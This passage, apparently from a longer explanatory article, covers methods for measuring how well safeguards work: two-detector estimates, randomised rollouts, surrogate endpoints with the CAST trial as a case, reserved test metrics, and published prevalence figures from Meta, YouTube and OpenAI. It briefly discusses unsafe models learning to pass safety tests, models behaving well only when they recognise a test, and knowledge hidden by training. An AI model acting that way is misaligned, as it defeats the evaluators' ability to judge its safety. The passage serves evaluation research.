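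Some violations are illegal or too dangerous to plant. Testers can't upload real child-abuse images to see whether a scanner finds them, but they could add the hash of a harmless picture to the list the scanner checks against, then upload that picture. This would test whether the matching works, but not whether the scanner recognises new abuse images.

### Comparing two detectors

Two detectors can reveal roughly how much both of them missed. Suppose a filter finds 400 confirmed scams, investigators who follow up victims' complaints find 300, and 200 appear in both lists. The filter caught 200 of the investigators' 300 scams, or two thirds. If it catches two thirds of all scams, its 400 finds imply a total of 600:

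total = 400 × 300 / 200 = 600

The two lists contain 500 different scams, so about 100 are missing from both. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that the detectors miss violations independently. Suppose there are 600 scams, half obvious and half well disguised, and each detector finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the disguised ones. Each finds 300, and 246 appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 366, so the company would conclude that about 12 scams had escaped both detectors, when 246 had. The formula underestimates the total when the detectors tend to find the same easy cases and miss the same hard ones.

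Two AI judges built on the same model are likely to share blind spots, which makes their lists overlap too much and the estimate too low. A text filter and payment records are a better pair, because rewording a request doesn't change where the money goes. Detectors that specialise in different kinds of scam overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. False alarms also inflate the estimate, since they rarely appear in both lists, so reviewers should confirm every case before counting it.

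### Randomised and staggered introduction

Even an accurate prevalence estimate doesn't show why prevalence changed. If scam-writing falls in the month a company launches a filter, the cause may be the filter, or it may be that the police arrested a gang. To separate these causes, the company can apply the filter to a random half of its users and compare the two halves over the same weeks. The arrests affect both halves, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the filter.

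The company has to measure harm the same way in both groups. It can't compare how much the filter blocked, because only one group has the filter. If reviewers read 10,000 random conversations from each group and find 50 violations without the filter and 25 with it, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

Displacement can make an experiment exaggerate the filter's benefit. Suppose each group has 100 scammers, and half of those who get the filter open new accounts that end up in the other group. The company would then see 50 scammers with the filter and 150 without it, an apparent two-thirds reduction, although all 200 are still active. Assigning whole countries to each group makes switching harder but not impossible. For example, when scam advertisements were blocked in Taiwan, Meta's algorithms moved them to other countries.

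Companies can also introduce a safeguard one region at a time, in random order, until every region has it. If prevalence falls in each region soon after the safeguard is introduced, but not in the regions that don't have it yet, an outside cause is unlikely. Random order matters because companies would otherwise tend to start where the problem is currently worst, and an unusually bad month is often followed by a better one even without a safeguard.

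*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures prevalence within many experiments at once. The method converts existing risk scores into prevalence estimates, using a calibration from the platform's daily labelled samples. In about 300 audits, its 95% confidence interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. But the calibration comes from the platform as a whole. If a new safeguard makes users disguise violations, the same score may correspond to a different rate of violations in the group with the safeguard. To test a safeguard that people try to evade, a company should label a new sample from each group.

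### Medicine's experience with substitute outcomes

Medical researchers have a long record of using proxy metrics, which they call *surrogate endpoints*. A trial may measure blood pressure instead of strokes because strokes take years to appear. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when this is safe. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and once you know the surrogate's value, knowing which treatment the patient had must tell you nothing more about the outcome. In symbols, for outcome T, surrogate S and treatment Z,

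P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The flag count fails this test, because about 3,000 flags can mean either 2,500 violations or 5,000.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows that a plausible surrogate can fail badly. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack as a risk factor for sudden death, but says nobody knew whether treating them reduced the risk. According to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the researchers took patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. The trial therefore compared patients in whom the drugs worked on the proxy.

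In the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, Journal Watch (1991) reports that 63 of 755 patients taking them (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* recounts that researchers then tested a third drug, moricizine, but stopped early because too many patients died of heart problems in the first two weeks. Irregular beats did predict death, but suppressing them with these drugs made death more likely. Similarly, a fall in bad answers on a safety test is weak evidence if nobody has checked what else the training changed.

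A company can use its past experiments to check how well a surrogate works. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) did this with 200 randomised tests at Netflix, comparing predictions from short-term data with results after two months. The predictions matched the results about 95% of the time on whether a change had a statistically significant effect. But of the changes predicted to be beneficial, 79% had a significant benefit after two months, and the predictions identified only 65% of the beneficial changes. An AI company could similarly check how often a fall in flags at past launches came with a fall in sampled prevalence. A good record would still be weak evidence that a fall in flags means a fall in prevalence for a new kind of safeguard that users evade in new ways.

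### When withholding a safeguard is wrong

An experiment leaves some people without the safeguard, and the people it might have protected are often not users. A scam victim, for example, never agreed to take part in a chatbot company's test. Withholding a safeguard is unethical if there is already good evidence that it prevents serious harm and the company could give it to everyone. It would clearly be wrong to turn off a working filter for child-abuse images to measure its benefit.

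The case for an experiment is stronger if nobody knows whether the safeguard helps. A message that refers distressed users to a crisis line might save lives, or it might make some of them end the conversation. In CAST, the placebo group was the safer one, though before the trial many people would have thought it was missing a useful treatment. Such an experiment still needs independent oversight and a rule for stopping early if one group does clearly worse.

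Several designs avoid withholding protection altogether or limit the delay:

- The company compares two versions of a safeguard, so that everyone has one.
- It introduces the safeguard in random order when it can't serve everyone at once. Waiting then results from limited capacity, not from the experiment.
- It compares conversations just above and just below the score at which the filter acts. These are nearly alike, so a sharp difference in what users do next probably comes from the filter.
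- It studies an accidental outage or a legal deadline that affected one country but not its neighbours.

The last two depend on assumptions that random assignment would make unnecessary. These assumptions can fail if users who know the threshold deliberately stay just below it, or if a country that passes a law was also changing in other ways.

### Reserved metrics and how they wear out

A reserved metric is kept out of training and performance targets to serve as an independent check. It becomes less reliable as people act on its results. For example, choosing the best of 100 models by their scores on a secret test makes the test less reliable, while running it 100 times and ignoring the scores does not.

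Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a reserved test by luck. If the developer retrains and retests after every failure, and none of the new versions is safer, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 64%. This assumes the developer learns nothing from the failures. In practice, staff notice which methods pass and develop those further, so the test gradually shapes the training even if nobody trains on its questions.

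Developers can slow this down by logging every use, limiting the number of attempts, and keeping another test for the final decision. An outside organisation can hold the questions and report only whether the model passed. A random sample of real traffic stays useful for longer than a fixed set of questions because new conversations arrive every month, but its result can still become a target. Pinterest, for instance, tracks its goals using the prevalence of violations, so its teams have a reason to favour narrow definitions of a violation.

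Training on a good metric can still make sense, even though it gives up the metric's value as a check. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models are safe, and a reserved test passes 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. Then 18 safe and 8 unsafe models pass, so 69% of the passing models are safe. Training on the test might raise the number of safe models to 80 but also teach the unsafe ones to pass it. If the test then passes 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones, 83% of the passing models are safe. But if training makes only 50 models safe, with the same pass rates, only 54% of the passing models are safe, which is worse than without training. The developer needs a different reserved metric to find out which has happened.

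### Published prevalence measures

Social media companies have published sampled prevalence for years. Facebook (2019) compared it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Facebook (2021) explained why it preferred prevalence to its "proactive rate", the share of removed hate speech that it had found before any user reported it. That rate had passed 97%, but the company pointed out that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Hate speech that the company doesn't find and no user reports has no effect on the rate.

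Meta has people label samples of content views, and for some violations it samples more heavily where they are more likely. It publishes a 95% range, or only an upper limit if the violation is very rare. The measurement covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but not private messages, so it misses scams that move from public posts to private messages.

Even a sampled measure can change for reasons unrelated to harm. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta says prevalence only "appeared to increase" because new training and procedures had changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Relabelling some of the old samples under the new procedures would show how much of the rise this explains.

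The same report announced that Meta would begin using AI to help measure prevalence. Meta's next *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of nudity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08%, down from 0.10–0.11%. Meta attributes the fall to using language models to find violations that it had been missing. That may be right, but Meta had also planned to change how it measured prevalence in that period. If similar models remove content and label the samples, both may miss the same violations, and measured prevalence would fall further than real prevalence. A set of samples labelled only by people would rule this out.

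Violent content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in late 2025 and had risen to 0.20–0.21% by mid-2026. Meta attributed the fall to its detection technology and the rise to world events. Without a comparison group, outsiders can't check either explanation.

YouTube publishes a similar measure, the *violative view rate*, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. It estimates the rate by having reviewers check a sample of viewed videos. When YouTube introduced the measure in April 2021, it put the rate for the last quarter of 2020 at 0.16–0.18%. Like Meta's prevalence, the measure suits harm that grows with the size of the audience. It would be a poor fit for a chatbot, because a conversation that helps one person plan a crime has only one viewer.

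OpenAI counts users and messages instead. Besides its figures for suicidal thoughts, it estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Its estimates for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. OpenAI doesn't give ranges for these estimates or report the sensitivity or specificity of its detection. If the 0.01% is the share of messages flagged, with no correction for errors, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 could account for all of it.

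OpenAI also had clinicians grade more than 1,800 responses. They found 39–52% fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. Any two clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. These figures measure agreement about ChatGPT's answers, so they don't show how reliably anyone can identify a user in crisis. If every response had a right grade and clinicians erred independently at the same rate, each clinician would be wrong about 13–18% of the time.

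Grading errors can hide part of a real improvement. Suppose undesirable responses fall from 30% to 10%, and graders misjudge 15% of responses of either kind. They would report a fall from 36% to 22%, so a reduction of two thirds would look like one of 39%. If graders were more lenient towards the new model's style, they could instead overstate the improvement.

### What each method can detect

The table covers the methods above, as well as outside retests (such as Reuters' test of Grok) and the retraining tests that reveal hidden knowledge in a model.

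| Method | Evasion | Displacement | Changed counting rules | Good behaviour only in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of unflagged traffic | Yes, if reviewers recognise the new forms | No, if users leave the sampled service | Yes, if reviewers keep the old rules | Yes, unless the misbehaviour is very rare |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | Only with newly measured sensitivity | No | No | No |
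| Planted violations | Only in the forms that testers plant | No | Yes, for the categories that testers plant | No |
| Two detectors | Yes, unless both miss the same forms | Only if one covers the new location | No | No |
| Randomised introduction, with sampled prevalence | Yes, if reviewers recognise the new forms | Only if the company also measures where users go | Yes, if reviewers keep the old rules | Yes, unless the misbehaviour is very rare |
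| Reserved metric | Yes, until people start optimising it | Only if it covers other services | Yes, if its definition stays fixed | Only if the model doesn't recognise it as a test |
| Outside retest | Yes, for the requests that testers try | Yes, if they also try other products | Yes, if they use their own definition | Only if the model doesn't recognise the testers |
| Retraining test | No | No | No | Yes, for knowledge that training has hidden |
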